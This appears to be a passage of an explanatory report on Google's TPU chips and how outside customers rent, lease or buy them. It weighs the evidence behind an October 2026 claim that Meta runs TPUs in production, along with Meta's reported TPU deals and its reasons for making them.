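# Google's TPUs at Meta and the sale of TPUs to outside customers

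## What is a TPU, and what does it mean to rent, lease or buy one?

On 22 October 2026, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported that Meta was running AI models in production on tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs (*Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). It also reported that Google was selling TPUs to outside customers for the first time, and that this threatened the dominance of Nvidia, whose chips run most of the world's AI.

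A company can use a TPU that it does not own, in a building its staff have never visited. Most outside users have used TPUs this way since 2018.

### The chip and the work it does

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Running one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU) can do this, but slowly, because it is designed for general use. Companies therefore add accelerators, which are chips designed specifically to speed up AI work.

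The commonest accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* describes it as a processor that began in computer graphics and whose parallel structure suits AI as well: drawing a picture and running a neural network both come down to a great many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs in AI. A TPU has no past in graphics. It is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip for one kind of job, and the job is the arithmetic of neural networks. ("Tensor" is the mathematical word for a table of numbers with any number of dimensions.)

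Specializing like this is risky because a chip takes years to design and AI methods change faster than that. According to *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), Google's own history of the chip, design lead Norm Jouppi said the team gave up the last 10 to 20 percent of optimization so that the chip would not be obsolete after a year.

Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights from data, which can take thousands of chips weeks or months for a large model. Inference runs the trained model to answer requests, and continues for as long as the model is in use. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, so buyers tend to judge an inference chip by how many tokens it produces per second or per dollar.

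A TPU is useful to a customer only if the customer's software runs on it. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta created, and PyTorch programs have mostly run on Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A PyTorch program typically sends its model to a device named "cuda". Google developed TPUs alongside its own frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX, so outsiders with PyTorch code had to either rewrite it or use an awkward adapter. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, describes software from Google and Meta that lets programmers change "cuda" to "tpu" and run the model, though not at the chip's best speed.

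### From Google's own use to outside sale

In the early 2010s, Google's engineers calculated that if hundreds of millions of people talked to Google for three minutes a day, the company would have to double the number of computers in its data centers, chief scientist Jeff Dean told Gartenberg. Google designed a chip, the TPU, to avoid doing that. It began using the first TPUs internally in 2015. The team had expected to build fewer than 10,000 of them and ended up building more than 100,000. That version did only inference. Its successor, which linked 256 chips into one machine that Google calls a pod, could also train models.

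Google revealed the TPU in 2016 and began renting it to outsiders in early 2018 through Google Cloud, its business of renting out computers over the internet. For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them this way, with one small exception. From 2019 Google sold the Edge TPU, a two-watt chip for cameras and other small devices, which is far too weak to run a large language model.

The Information reported in autumn 2025 that Google planned to sell its data-center TPUs too. In April 2026, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that Google would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers" (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). According to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi disclosed in July that the first deliveries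 took place between April and June. The deliveries therefore began some months before the Tom's Hardware report.

By then Google had announced its eighth generation of TPUs, but outside customers could not yet use it much. In November 2026 Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, listed the seventh generation, Ironwood, as generally available and all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". These include the TPU 8t, for training, and the TPU 8i, for inference.

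### Three ways to get one

A company can now rent TPUs from Google Cloud, lease them for years from an intermediary, or buy them. The important difference is who owns the chips, because they lose value each year as newer ones come out, even if they sit unused. The owner bears that loss unless a contract shifts it to someone else.

| | Renting from Google Cloud | Leasing through an intermediary | Buying a system |
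| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the chips? | Google | The intermediary | The customer |
| Whose building are they in? | Google's | One that the intermediary provides | The customer's |
| Who runs the hardware? | Google | The intermediary | The customer, with Google's software |
| Who loses if they stand idle? | Google, except for hours that a customer has reserved | The customer during the lease, the intermediary and its lenders afterwards | The customer |

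A customer who **rents** TPUs asks for a "slice" of a pod (a full Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips), uses it over the internet, and pays by the chip-hour. Redress Compliance, a consultancy, gives Ironwood's price in one US region as $12.00 per chip-hour on demand, $8.40 with a one-year commitment and $5.40 with a three-year commitment. A customer willing to queue, with no assurance of when chips will come free, pays $6.00. The consultancy treats the $12.00 more as a starting point for negotiation than as a price anyone should expect to pay. The discounts for commitment seem to be settled policy, because Google Cloud's 2024 price list took the same 30 percent off for one year and 55 percent off for three on an older chip, the TPU v5p, which was listed at $4.20 on demand, $2.94 with a one-year commitment and $1.89 with a three-year commitment.

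Google bills for the time that a customer holds the chips, whether or not they are computing anything. Under the terms in an old version of Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, charges accrue for as long as the machine is ready for use. An on-demand customer can stop paying by returning the chips, but a customer with a three-year commitment gives up that right in exchange for the discount. At these prices, one Ironwood chip costs about $105,000 for a year of continuous use on demand and about $47,000 a year at the three-year rate. The commitment therefore saves money only for a customer who would otherwise rent the chip more than 45 percent of the time.

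**Leasing** puts another company between Google and the user. In May, Blackstone (2026), an investment firm and the world's largest provider of data centers, announced a joint venture with Google to offer TPUs together with the data-center space, networking and staff to operate them. Google supplies the hardware and software. Blackstone's funds are investing an initial $5 billion, and the venture, now called Crux AI, expects to have its first 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. Blackstone holds the majority stake, according to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google's new TPU cloud*.

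Crux buys its chips largely with borrowed money. It had a $22 billion loan, secured by the chips and its customer contracts, that it wanted to raise to as much as $29 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*. This is probably why such leases run for years. A lender wants income that will repay the loan before the chips are out of date, and a long contract provides it because the customer normally owes the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The lease that Meta was negotiating with Crux at the start of December 2026 would run for five years, according to another Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*. If a customer stops paying, or leaves at the end of its term and nobody replaces it, Crux and its banks are left with the hardware. Google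 will already have been paid for the chips by then, but as a part-owner of Crux it would share in the loss.

Leasing also makes the word "sold" ambiguous. When Crux buys a TPU from Google and leases it to Meta, Google has sold the chip to an outside company, but Meta has not bought it. The chip does not have to be in or near a Meta data center.

Crux is what the industry calls a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius are among the leading neoclouds. A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on the largest scale, usually with a general cloud business that also sells storage, databases and other services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the standard examples, and people generally include Meta because of the size of its data centers. Neoclouds are small by comparison. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, quoted in CIO Dive's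 coverage of the Blackstone venture, put them at 5 percent of the cloud market, with a substantially larger share of the AI part. Senior executives at CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius told The Information in spring 2026 that they did not plan to adopt TPUs soon, which may be one reason Google helped start a neocloud that would.

**Buying.** A buyer gets what Google calls a TPU system. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told investors in October that this means much more than a chip. The system combines the hardware with storage, networking, system software and compilers, the programs that translate a model into instructions for the chip. It goes into the customer's own data center, and the customer carries the whole risk of idle or outdated chips from the day they arrive. In return,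 the customer decides what runs on them and for how long, and faces no rent increases. In April, Pichai gave the example of financial trading firms, which wanted TPUs in their own data centers for demanding AI work.

Google receives rent over the life of a contract, but its hardware revenue depends on when the chips ship. Ashkenazi warned in April that hardware revenue would therefore fluctuate from quarter to quarter. She expected a small part of the revenue from the first sales agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. It is less clear how much support a buyer gets after delivery. Ghoshal pointed out in July that Ashkenazi had neither named the customers nor described the commercial arrangements, which would determine such things as who repairs the machines.

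### Why the deals count megawatts

Large computing deals are commonly measured by electrical power. Blackstone's announcement gives a figure of 500 megawatts but no number of chips. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of those contracts, signed in June 2026, as about 1.6 gigawatts. A megawatt is a million watts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

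Electricity is a sensible unit because it is often in short supply. According to eWeek's *Google, Blackstone Plan $5B TPU Cloud Venture for AI Compute*, access to chips now depends on whether power, cooling, networking and space are all available at the same time, and the power supply limits how many chips the rest can serve. Power is also a more durable measure than a chip count, because a five-year contract will probably outlast its first generation of chips, while the building's grid connection stays the same.

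A megawatt measures electricity, however, and is a poor guide to computing capacity. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a paper from Google, reports a 30-fold rise in peak performance per watt across five generations of training chips, including a six-fold rise from the TPU v5p to Ironwood. At peak performance, 500 megawatts of Ironwood chips can therefore do about six times as much arithmetic as 500 megawatts of the v5p, which Google introduced in 2023.

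Power capacity can be roughly converted into a number of chips. Techzine's *Google launches long awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would have up to one million TPUs, and more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. If both figures describe the same machines, each chip needs at least a kilowatt, presumably including its share of cooling and networking, and Crux's 500 megawatts would support at most half a million chips.

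Converting megawatts into dollars is harder. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, estimated in August 2026 that Google would sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for $84 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. That is about $26 million per megawatt. Crux's loan of $22 billion for 500 megawatts implies a much higher figure, $44 million per megawatt. That figure is too high if the loan also pays for capacity that Crux plans to add later, which is quite possible.

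## What was reported about TPUs at Meta in October 2026, and does it hold up?

The Tom's Hardware article of 22 October 2026, by Shane Downing, was mainly about software. On its developer blog, Google had announced a new version of SGLang, a program for serving AI models, that works with PyTorch on TPUs. Until then, running SGLang on TPUs had required Google's framework, JAX. Downing wrote that, through the new version, TPUs "now serve AI in production at Meta". He also reported that Google had announced a matching version of vLLM, another widely used serving program.

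The headline contains three larger claims: that TPUs run in Meta's data centers, that Google is selling them to outside customers for the first time, and that this threatens Nvidia's dominance. A new version of SGLang is weak evidence for any of them, because the program works the same way whether Meta owns the chips or rents them by the hour. Google had begun delivering TPUs to customers between April and June, so a sale to Meta may not have been the first. The threat to Nvidia depends on prices, supply and software, and on many customers besides Meta. There is good evidence that Meta uses TPUs, but very little that the chips are in Meta's own data centers.

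### What "in production" means

SGLang is an inference engine, a program that schedules many users' requests on the chips that run a model. Answering requests one at a time would waste most of the chips' capacity, so SGLang groups them into a batch and adds new ones as others finish. For each request, the chips first process the whole prompt and then generate the answer token by token. SGLang stores the intermediate results so that the chips don't have to reprocess all the earlier text for every new token. When several requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions, SGLang can reuse the stored results. In July, LMSYS (2026), a research organization closely involved with SGLang, reported that the engine was running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and handling trillions of tokens a day.

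Engineers call a system "in production" when it has moved past testing and real users or business processes depend on it, whatever its size. An Ironwood host, the computer that controls the accelerators, has four chips, according to SGLang's documentation for TPUs. Meta could truthfully use the term for an internal tool that serves some of its employees from a few such hosts, or for a service that answers the public's questions using tens of thousands of chips.

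Downing's sentence is also only about inference, so it doesn't show that Meta trains models on TPUs or uses them for all its AI services. SGLang handles language models and models that generate images or video. Facebook and Instagram use a different kind of model, recommendation models, to choose which posts and ads people see, and these matter a great deal to Meta's business. According to Simpson, the team behind TorchTPU, the software that connects PyTorch to TPUs, had checked by October that it works with TorchRec, a PyTorch library for building recommendation models. Meta may therefore have wider plans for TPUs, but passing a compatibility check is still far from production use.

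### The announcements around 20 October

Google and Meta had been working towards this for more than a year. Google started TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025. "Mixed fleets are the new standard," van Greunen, Basile and Ko wrote in *TorchTPU* (2026), their slides for a PyTorch conference in Paris. Jana van Greunen is Meta's director of PyTorch engineering, and the other two lead the TorchTPU work at Google. They used "mixed fleet" to mean a combination of GPUs, TPUs and custom chips, with different jobs going to different hardware. A company can use a mixed fleet without owning all the chips.

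On 30 July, Google Cloud and RadixArk, a startup that helps maintain SGLang, announced that a PyTorch version of SGLang for TPUs would arrive later in the year. RadixArk was apparently still working on it in September, when SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, thanked the RadixArk team for the effort.

On Tuesday 20 October, the first day of a PyTorch conference in San Jose, Google and Meta released TorchTPU as open source, which lets anyone read, use and change the code. Simpson wrote in the announcement that some of Google Cloud's largest customers already used TorchTPU in production, for both training and inference, but did not name them. The same day, two Google managers announced llm-d 1.0, a program that coordinates many inference servers (Lohmeyer and Horgan, 2026, *llm-d 1.0, an open source stack for distributed inference*). An engine such as SGLang runs a model on a group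 of chips, and llm-d decides which group should get each request. It can divide the work between TPUs and GPUs, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October*.

News of TorchTPU spread on Wednesday. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), a Chinese report, listed SGLang among the tools that Google had connected to TPUs. It also relayed TechCrunch's suggestion that Google might be trying to break Nvidia's dominance of AI, so that idea was circulating before Downing's article. It gave Zenteiq.ai, an Indian AI developer, as an example of a company whose inference had benefited from the new software.

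By Thursday 22 October, Google had published its post about SGLang, and Tom's Hardware reported the production use at Meta. On Saturday, HardverFokusz.hu's *A Meta a Google AI-chipjeit használja a PyTorch-hoz* (2026), a Hungarian article on the same news, reported that the developers planned to support DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open model, and to hold an SGLang summit in San Francisco in November. They also wanted to reach the point by 2027 where new open models run on TPUs immediately. The article's speed comparison with Nvidia's hardware is for vLLM, so it does not measure Meta's service.

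This order of events suggests that Meta began using the new SGLang quite recently. If RadixArk was still developing the software in September, Meta either tried an unfinished version before the public could or put it into service within weeks. Neither would be surprising, since Meta helped write TorchTPU. But Meta could have been using TPUs for much longer, because other software for them already existed, including the JAX version of SGLang.

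### The evidence that Meta uses TPUs

The statement about Meta came from Google, which has an interest in advertising such a large customer. It is still credible, because Meta's engineers work with Google's on TorchTPU and Meta could easily contradict a false statement about its own systems.

Some evidence also comes from outside the two companies. On 5 November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) named Meta as a TPU customer, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Oracle. The three write for SemiAnalysis, which maintains its own model of the accelerator market and had reported in November 2025 that Google was selling TPUs to outside customers, so their list probably draws on more than Google's blog post. The Hungarian article is much weaker evidence, since it appears to repeat the announcement that Downing had already covered.

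Using TPUs also fits what Meta has said about its hardware. In a post about MTIA, the family of AI chips it develops with Broadcom, Meta said it was committed to "a diverse silicon portfolio" from inside and outside the company. It also said it had put hundreds of thousands of its own chips into production. There seems to be no comparable public figure for the TPUs it was using in October, so it is impossible to tell whether they were doing a noticeable share of Meta's AI work or were a small addition to it.

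They were probably Ironwood chips. SGLang's developers focus on Ironwood when building and testing the new version, and Google had not yet made the eighth generation generally available.

It is harder to say which models Meta serves on TPUs. One candidate is Muse Spark Open, an open model from Meta. SGLang's documentation lists it among the models the new version covers. In November, *Optimizing Muse Spark Open on TPU v7 with SGLang-TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) presented work by RadixArk's engineers on tuning it for Ironwood. But other companies can run an open model too, and instructions for serving it on TPUs are useful to them whether or not Meta serves it that way.

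A model's place on SGLang's list does not even prove that anybody serves it in production. According to the documentation, coverage ranges from instructions for serving a model to formal tests of its accuracy. For Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, the only coverage so far is a test that a small version compiles, using dummy weights in place of the trained ones. The test can show that the software accepts the model's structure, but not that the full model gives good answers at a useful speed.

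### Where the chips are

"In production at Meta" could mean that the TPUs are in Meta's own data centers or that Meta rents them from Google Cloud. If they are in Meta's data centers, Meta has provided space, power and cooling for a competitor's machines, its staff have had to learn to operate them, and it has probably bought them. If Meta rents them, they are in Google's buildings and Google runs them.

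The claim that the TPUs are in Meta's own buildings rests on the Tom's Hardware headline. Downing's opening sentence uses only the phrase "at Meta", a natural way to describe software that a company uses, wherever the computers are. HardverFokusz.hu also reported production use without placing the chips in Meta's buildings. The headline writer may have read "at Meta" as a location, but that is a guess.

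Meta is more likely to be renting TPUs than buying them. In the announcement, Simpson described the companies that used TorchTPU in production as Google Cloud customers, most of whom rent. Meta is presumably one of these companies, since it helped develop the software. It could still be a buyer, however, because Google Cloud also sells TPU systems.

The timing of Google's sales is better evidence. By October 2026, Google had been delivering TPUs to customers' own data centers for six months at most, and it didn't expect most of the revenue from its first sales agreements until 2027. So most of the TPUs that outside customers used were probably still in Google's buildings.

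Meta could still have been among the first buyers. Google had not named the customers who received the early deliveries, and Meta has the data centers and engineers to run TPUs. Even one small shipment would make the headline literally true. A lease from Crux AI cannot explain the October report, because Crux had no capacity running yet.

The claim that TPUs were running in Meta's data centers is therefore unproven, and the chips were more likely in Google's. Either company could settle the question by saying where the machines are.

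## Why does Meta want Google's chips, and what has it agreed to?

Neither Meta nor Google has published a contract for TPUs, so outsiders know the terms only from news reports that cite unnamed sources. According to these reports, Meta has agreed to rent TPUs, has discussed buying some, and was close to renting many more at the start of December 2026. Its main reason seems to be that it cannot get enough computing power soon enough from anyone else.

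### The dealings with Google so far

Meta was a Google customer before the two companies were known to be discussing TPUs. In August 2025 it agreed to buy $10 billion of cloud services over six years, according to ETCentric's *Meta Secures $10 Billion Deal with Google Cloud for AI Efforts* (2025), which calls this the first agreement between Meta and Google Cloud. *Meta Strikes $10 Billion Cloud Deal With Google to Boost AI Capacity* (Jackson, 2025) attributes the news to anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. It is unclear whether the deal covered any TPUs.

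The talks about TPUs became public that November. Reuters' *Meta in talks to spend billions on Google's chips, The Information reports* described two possible arrangements, again attributed to unnamed people. Meta might rent TPUs from Google Cloud as early as 2026, and might spend billions of dollars on TPUs for its own data centers from 2027.

By late February 2026, Meta had apparently signed a multi-year contract for the rental, worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*, which also relies on The Information. Meta wanted these chips to develop new AI models, which presumably means training them, whereas the use Google made public in October was inference. Meta may have extended its use of TPUs between October and February, or it may have planned both uses from the start.

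Rappler reported that the talks about buying TPUs continued, with 2027 still the earliest date, but that their status was unclear. Some coverage did not separate the possible purchase from the rental agreement. For example, heise's *Nvidia competition* says that Meta wants to buy its own TPUs and then immediately gives the size of the agreement, so a reader could easily mistake the rental contract for a purchase.

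Faisal also mentions an April Bloomberg report that Meta had signed a multibillion-dollar deal to use TPUs through Google Cloud over several years. The Information described the February contract in almost the same terms. This may be the same deal, so it would be unwise to count it twice.

On 2 December, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to two more deals, each worth tens of billions of dollars. One is a lease of about 375 of the 500 megawatts of TPUs that Crux AI, the joint venture of Blackstone and Google, plans to rent out in 2027. The other is a separate contract with Google Cloud, of unknown capacity. Meta, Google and Blackstone declined to comment, and Crux did not reply. 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the same report, adds that the terms were still under negotiation and could change. It gives a five-year term for the Google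 Cloud deal, whereas Faisal gives that term for the Crux lease, so the length of each contract is uncertain. As of 5 December, there were no reports that Meta had signed either deal.

"Tens of billions" is too vague a figure to work out what Meta would pay per chip. If each Ironwood chip needs at least a kilowatt, 375 megawatts can power at most 375,000 of them. For that many chips running continuously for five years, $20 billion would come to about $1.20 per chip-hour and $90 billion to about $5.50. Google's public price for a three-year commitment is $5.40 per chip-hour, so Meta could be getting a very large discount or none at all.

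Neither deal would bring TPUs into Meta's own buildings. If the purchase talks have led to an order, nobody seems to have reported it.

### How the TPU deals compare with Meta's other supplies

The February contract came at the end of a month in which Meta had ordered far more from other companies. It signed a deal with Nvidia for current and future AI chips, and AMD, the other large GPU maker, said it would sell Meta up to $60 billion worth of chips, according to Rappler. The AMD deal covers six gigawatts, according to Particle.news' *Meta Strikes Multi-Year, Multibillion-Dollar Deal to Rent Google TPUs*. The Decoder puts Meta's planned purchases from Nvidia and AMD at millions of GPUs. The companies announced these deals themselves, unlike the TPU contracts.

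Meta also has its own chips, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), the first of which it built for recommendation models. It rents capacity from other firms too. In June it signed for 1.6 gigawatts with the data-center company Crusoe, at sites in Texas and Missouri, Stan reported.

| Supplier and date | What Meta gets | Power | Value | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud, August 2025 | Cloud services for six years | Unknown | $10 billion | Unnamed sources |
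| Nvidia, February 2026 | Current and future GPUs | Unknown (about 1.4 GW per million chips) | Unknown | Announced |
| AMD, February 2026 | GPUs | 6 GW | Up to $60 billion | Announced |
| Google Cloud, February 2026 | Rented TPUs for several years | Unknown (perhaps 0.03 to 0.1 GW) | Several billion dollars | Unnamed sources |
| Crusoe, June 2026 | Computing capacity | About 1.6 GW | Unknown | Reported as signed |
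| Crux AI, December 2026 | Leased TPUs, probably for five years | About 0.375 GW | Tens of billions of dollars | Unnamed sources, still under negotiation |
| Google Cloud, December 2026 | Rented TPUs | Unknown | Tens of billions of dollars | Unnamed sources, still under negotiation |
| MTIA | Meta's own chips, hundreds of thousands so far | Unknown | Unknown | Stated by Meta |

The power figures in parentheses are rough estimates. The Nvidia estimate uses heise's figure of 1,400 watts for a B300, a recent Nvidia GPU, and leaves out cooling and networking. The estimate for the February TPU contract assumes that Meta is paying $5 billion over three years. At the public three-year price, that would rent about 35,000 Ironwood chips, which need about 35 megawatts. With a two-thirds discount, the same amount would rent enough chips to use about 100 megawatts. At either price, the Crux lease alone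 would multiply Meta's supply of TPUs several times over.

Meta's TPU capacity would still be small beside its GPU orders. Measured by power, the AMD agreement is 16 times the size of the Crux lease, and the Crusoe contracts are more than four times its size. If the new Google Cloud deal is about as big as the Crux lease, the two together would come to 750 megawatts, an eighth of what AMD has agreed to supply.

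Comparing only the dollar figures could make Meta's purchase from Google's side look nearly as large as its purchase from AMD, because the two prices cover different things. AMD's $60 billion for six gigawatts is $10 million per megawatt, whereas even at $20 billion the Crux lease would cost about $53 million per megawatt. AMD is selling chips, which Meta must house, power and run at its own expense. Crux's price also covers the data center, the staff and the interest on its loan for the whole term.

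### Why Meta would want another supplier

The best-supported reason is a shortage of computing power. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the company was short of supply and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future. Even its core business could have profitably used more computing power than it could get, so Meta was trying to obtain as much capacity as it could for 2026 and 2027.

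More GPUs would not fully solve this, because they also need buildings and electricity. Faisal writes that data-center delays across the United States are limiting the supply of computing power, and that the neocloud CoreWeave has sold most of its capacity through 2027. Crux is offering chips with a building and a power supply in the year when Meta most wants them. A company this short of capacity would probably rent any accelerator that ran its software tolerably well, so the lease is weak evidence that Meta thinks TPUs are better than GPUs.

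In exchange for the speed, Meta would give up some freedom to choose chips later. Li said that for 2028 and beyond, the company was securing land and power but waiting to choose chips until it knew what it needed. A five-year lease that starts in 2027, by contrast, ties Meta to particular chips until about 2032.

**Price** probably matters too, though the evidence is thinner. heise expects Meta to pay less for each TPU than for an accelerator from Nvidia or AMD. In its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) attributed its spending outlook mainly to higher component prices, which would make a cheaper chip attractive. But Google has to buy components too and may pass on the increases. TPUs might also save electricity, which would be useful where power is scarce. heise estimates that an Ironwood chip draws 1,000 watts against the B300's 1,400, with a peak speed only 8 percent lower.

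A second source of chips could also give Meta more bargaining power with Nvidia. SiliconANGLE (2026) presented the February deal as a step in diversifying away from Nvidia, and heise adds that none of the largest data-center companies wants to depend on a single supplier. Li similarly said that MTIA, Meta's own chips, would provide "supply chain leverage". To gain that leverage, Meta would only have to convince Nvidia that it could place its next order elsewhere, which would not require many TPUs. Meta's work with Google on TorchTPU makes such a switch more believable.

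It is hard to tell whether the TPU talks have lowered the prices Meta pays Nvidia, because those prices are not public. The talks came to light about three months before Meta signed with Nvidia, but the timing is at most weak evidence that they helped. The chip shortage also makes bargaining a less convincing explanation, because a supplier that can sell everything it makes has little to fear from a customer who threatens to leave. The threat should be worth more once chips are plentiful again. Tens of billions of dollars is also a lot to spend on bargaining power, so if Meta signs the December deals, it will be mostly because it wants to use the chips.

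The evidence is weakest for the idea that Meta wants TPUs because they suit particular tasks. On the July call, Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JP Morgan, asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, why Meta was buying capacity from others while other companies were offering to buy Meta's. He asked whether the purchases were a stopgap or whether Meta was matching chips to training and inference. Zuckerberg answered that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and did not address matching chips. Neither he nor Li mentioned Google or TPUs on the call.

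Meta does have work that could go to whichever chip is cheapest. A language model now processes every public post in Instagram's main feed and in Reels, its short videos, to work out what each one is about. No user is waiting for most of those results, so a somewhat slower chip would do if it cost less. Zuckerberg also expects simpler, more efficient models to answer the vast majority of the public's requests, and for those the cost of inference matters most. But the February contract was for developing models, and by October Meta was using TPUs for inference. It looks more like Meta is using TPUs wherever it is short of computing capacity than choosing them for one particular kind of work.

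### The price of mixed hardware and a rival's chips

With TPUs, Meta has to support at least four kinds of accelerator, including Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and its own. Each needs tuned code, separate tests and engineers who know its faults. Mixing them also reduces flexibility, because a job that runs only on GPUs cannot move to idle TPUs when the GPUs are full. Meta must either prepare the job for both or leave some chips idle.

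These costs would rule out the idea for most companies, but Meta is large enough to bear them because much of the engineering has to be done only once, no matter how many chips it then uses. Its capital spending in 2026 is about $140 billion, so saving even 1 percent would free $1.4 billion a year, enough to pay many engineers. Renting also spares Meta the work of running the machines.

Dependence on Google is a harder problem. Google and Meta compete in advertising and AI models. If Meta rented TPUs from Google, Google would know roughly how much capacity Meta had and when it wanted more. Google also decides who gets new TPUs first, and its own AI teams want them too. Nvidia has power over its customers as well, but it does not sell advertising, and a company that falls out with one cloud provider can rent Nvidia's GPUs from another. A Meta team that had tuned its software for TPUs would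 have few other places to run it without Google's cooperation.

When an analyst asked Zuckerberg in July whether Meta could simply use open models from other companies, he said that depending on those companies' decisions was risky and that Meta needed control over its own models. He wasn't talking about chips, but a company that worries about losing access to another company's models has similar reasons to worry about depending on another company's hardware.

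Meta seems to have dealt with the danger by keeping its TPU contracts small relative to its GPU orders. A long lease would also help, because it would give Meta a legal claim to the capacity until it expired, though not to the next generation of chips. Owning TPUs would protect Meta more, since Google could not take back machines in Meta's data centers, but Meta would still need Google for software updates and replacements.

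### Meta's spending and its plan to sell computing power

Meta spent $34.9 billion between July and September 2026 on capital goods, mainly data centers and the equipment in them, up from $19.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Investors had expected about $41 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*). Meta forecast $135 billion to $145 billion for the full year (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). It spent a little over $85 billion in the first nine months, so it would have to spend roughly $50 billion to $60 billion in the last three to meet that forecast. Delays in construction or deliveries could explain the gap, and either would make rented capacity more attractive.

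The spending has used up Meta's spare cash. Its free cash flow, the money left from its operations after capital spending, fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter from $10.6 billion a year earlier, Gerut writes. Meta (2026) reports in its second-quarter results that its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion at the end of June. In July the company brought in the investment firm BlackRock to help develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas, and in October it announced a new class of shares that would let it raise more money.

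A lease helps here because it spreads the payments over several years. Rent also usually counts as a running cost, so it does not appear in capital spending. Li named payments to outside cloud companies as one reason Meta's costs rose in the second quarter, and those payments probably included any rent for TPUs. Finance leases, which roughly are those covering most of an asset's useful life or value, are an exception. Meta counts the principal it repays on them as capital spending. The Crux lease might qualify, since five years is a long time in the life of an AI chip.

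At $20 billion each over five years, the two December deals would cost Meta $8 billion a year, or about 6 percent of its 2026 capital spending. However, the deals could be worth several times as much.

Meta has meanwhile been considering whether to rent out computing power itself. On 1 July, Bloomberg reported that the company was building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity (Stanciuc, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*, 2026). Meta's shares rose more than 10 percent that day. CoreWeave's fell 10.8 percent and Nebius's fell 12.4 percent (The News International, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*, 2026). Investors feared that Meta, one of their main customers, would spend less with them and compete against them. About a week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

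The news set off worries about a glut, according to 财联社, but Zuckerberg publicly denied that Meta had too much computing power. If it did, it would seem to have no need of Google's. He explained on the July call that other companies were offering Meta considerably more for its capacity than Meta had paid for it. He thought that selling AI services would usually earn a higher margin than selling raw computing power, and that it would be foolish to sell all of the capacity for a quick profit. But he wanted to be able to sell some when that made sense.

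This is consistent with a real shortage, which would lead to high offers, but it also suggests that Meta's need for TPUs depends on their price. If Meta can rent out a GPU for more than it pays to rent an equivalent TPU, it can move its own work to TPUs, rent out the GPUs and keep the difference. Meta would be well placed to do this because most outside customers have software written for Nvidia's chips and would pay extra to avoid changing it, while Meta's engineers have helped make PyTorch run on TPUs. No one has reported that Meta is planning such a swap, but the December deals would make it possible.

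Meta could rent out TPUs it no longer needed through its cloud business, but this would do little to protect it from the risk of a long lease. If demand for AI fell, Meta would probably have spare capacity at the same time as everyone else, and the rent it could charge would drop while its payments to Crux and Google stayed the same. Meta would also need permission to sublet the chips, and the reports do not say whether the contracts would allow it.

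## Was Meta the first outside customer to get TPUs, and who else has them?

Meta was not the first outside customer to use TPUs, and there is no evidence that it was the first to buy them. Other customers had been renting the chips from Google Cloud since 2018. OpenAI started renting them in 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about Google's recent deals. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, four months before Meta signed its first known contract for them.

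In 2026, Google began selling its data-center TPUs to customers who wanted them in their own buildings. The Tom's Hardware headline is therefore right if "for the first time" refers to the year, but wrong if it refers to October or to Meta.

### What "first" could mean

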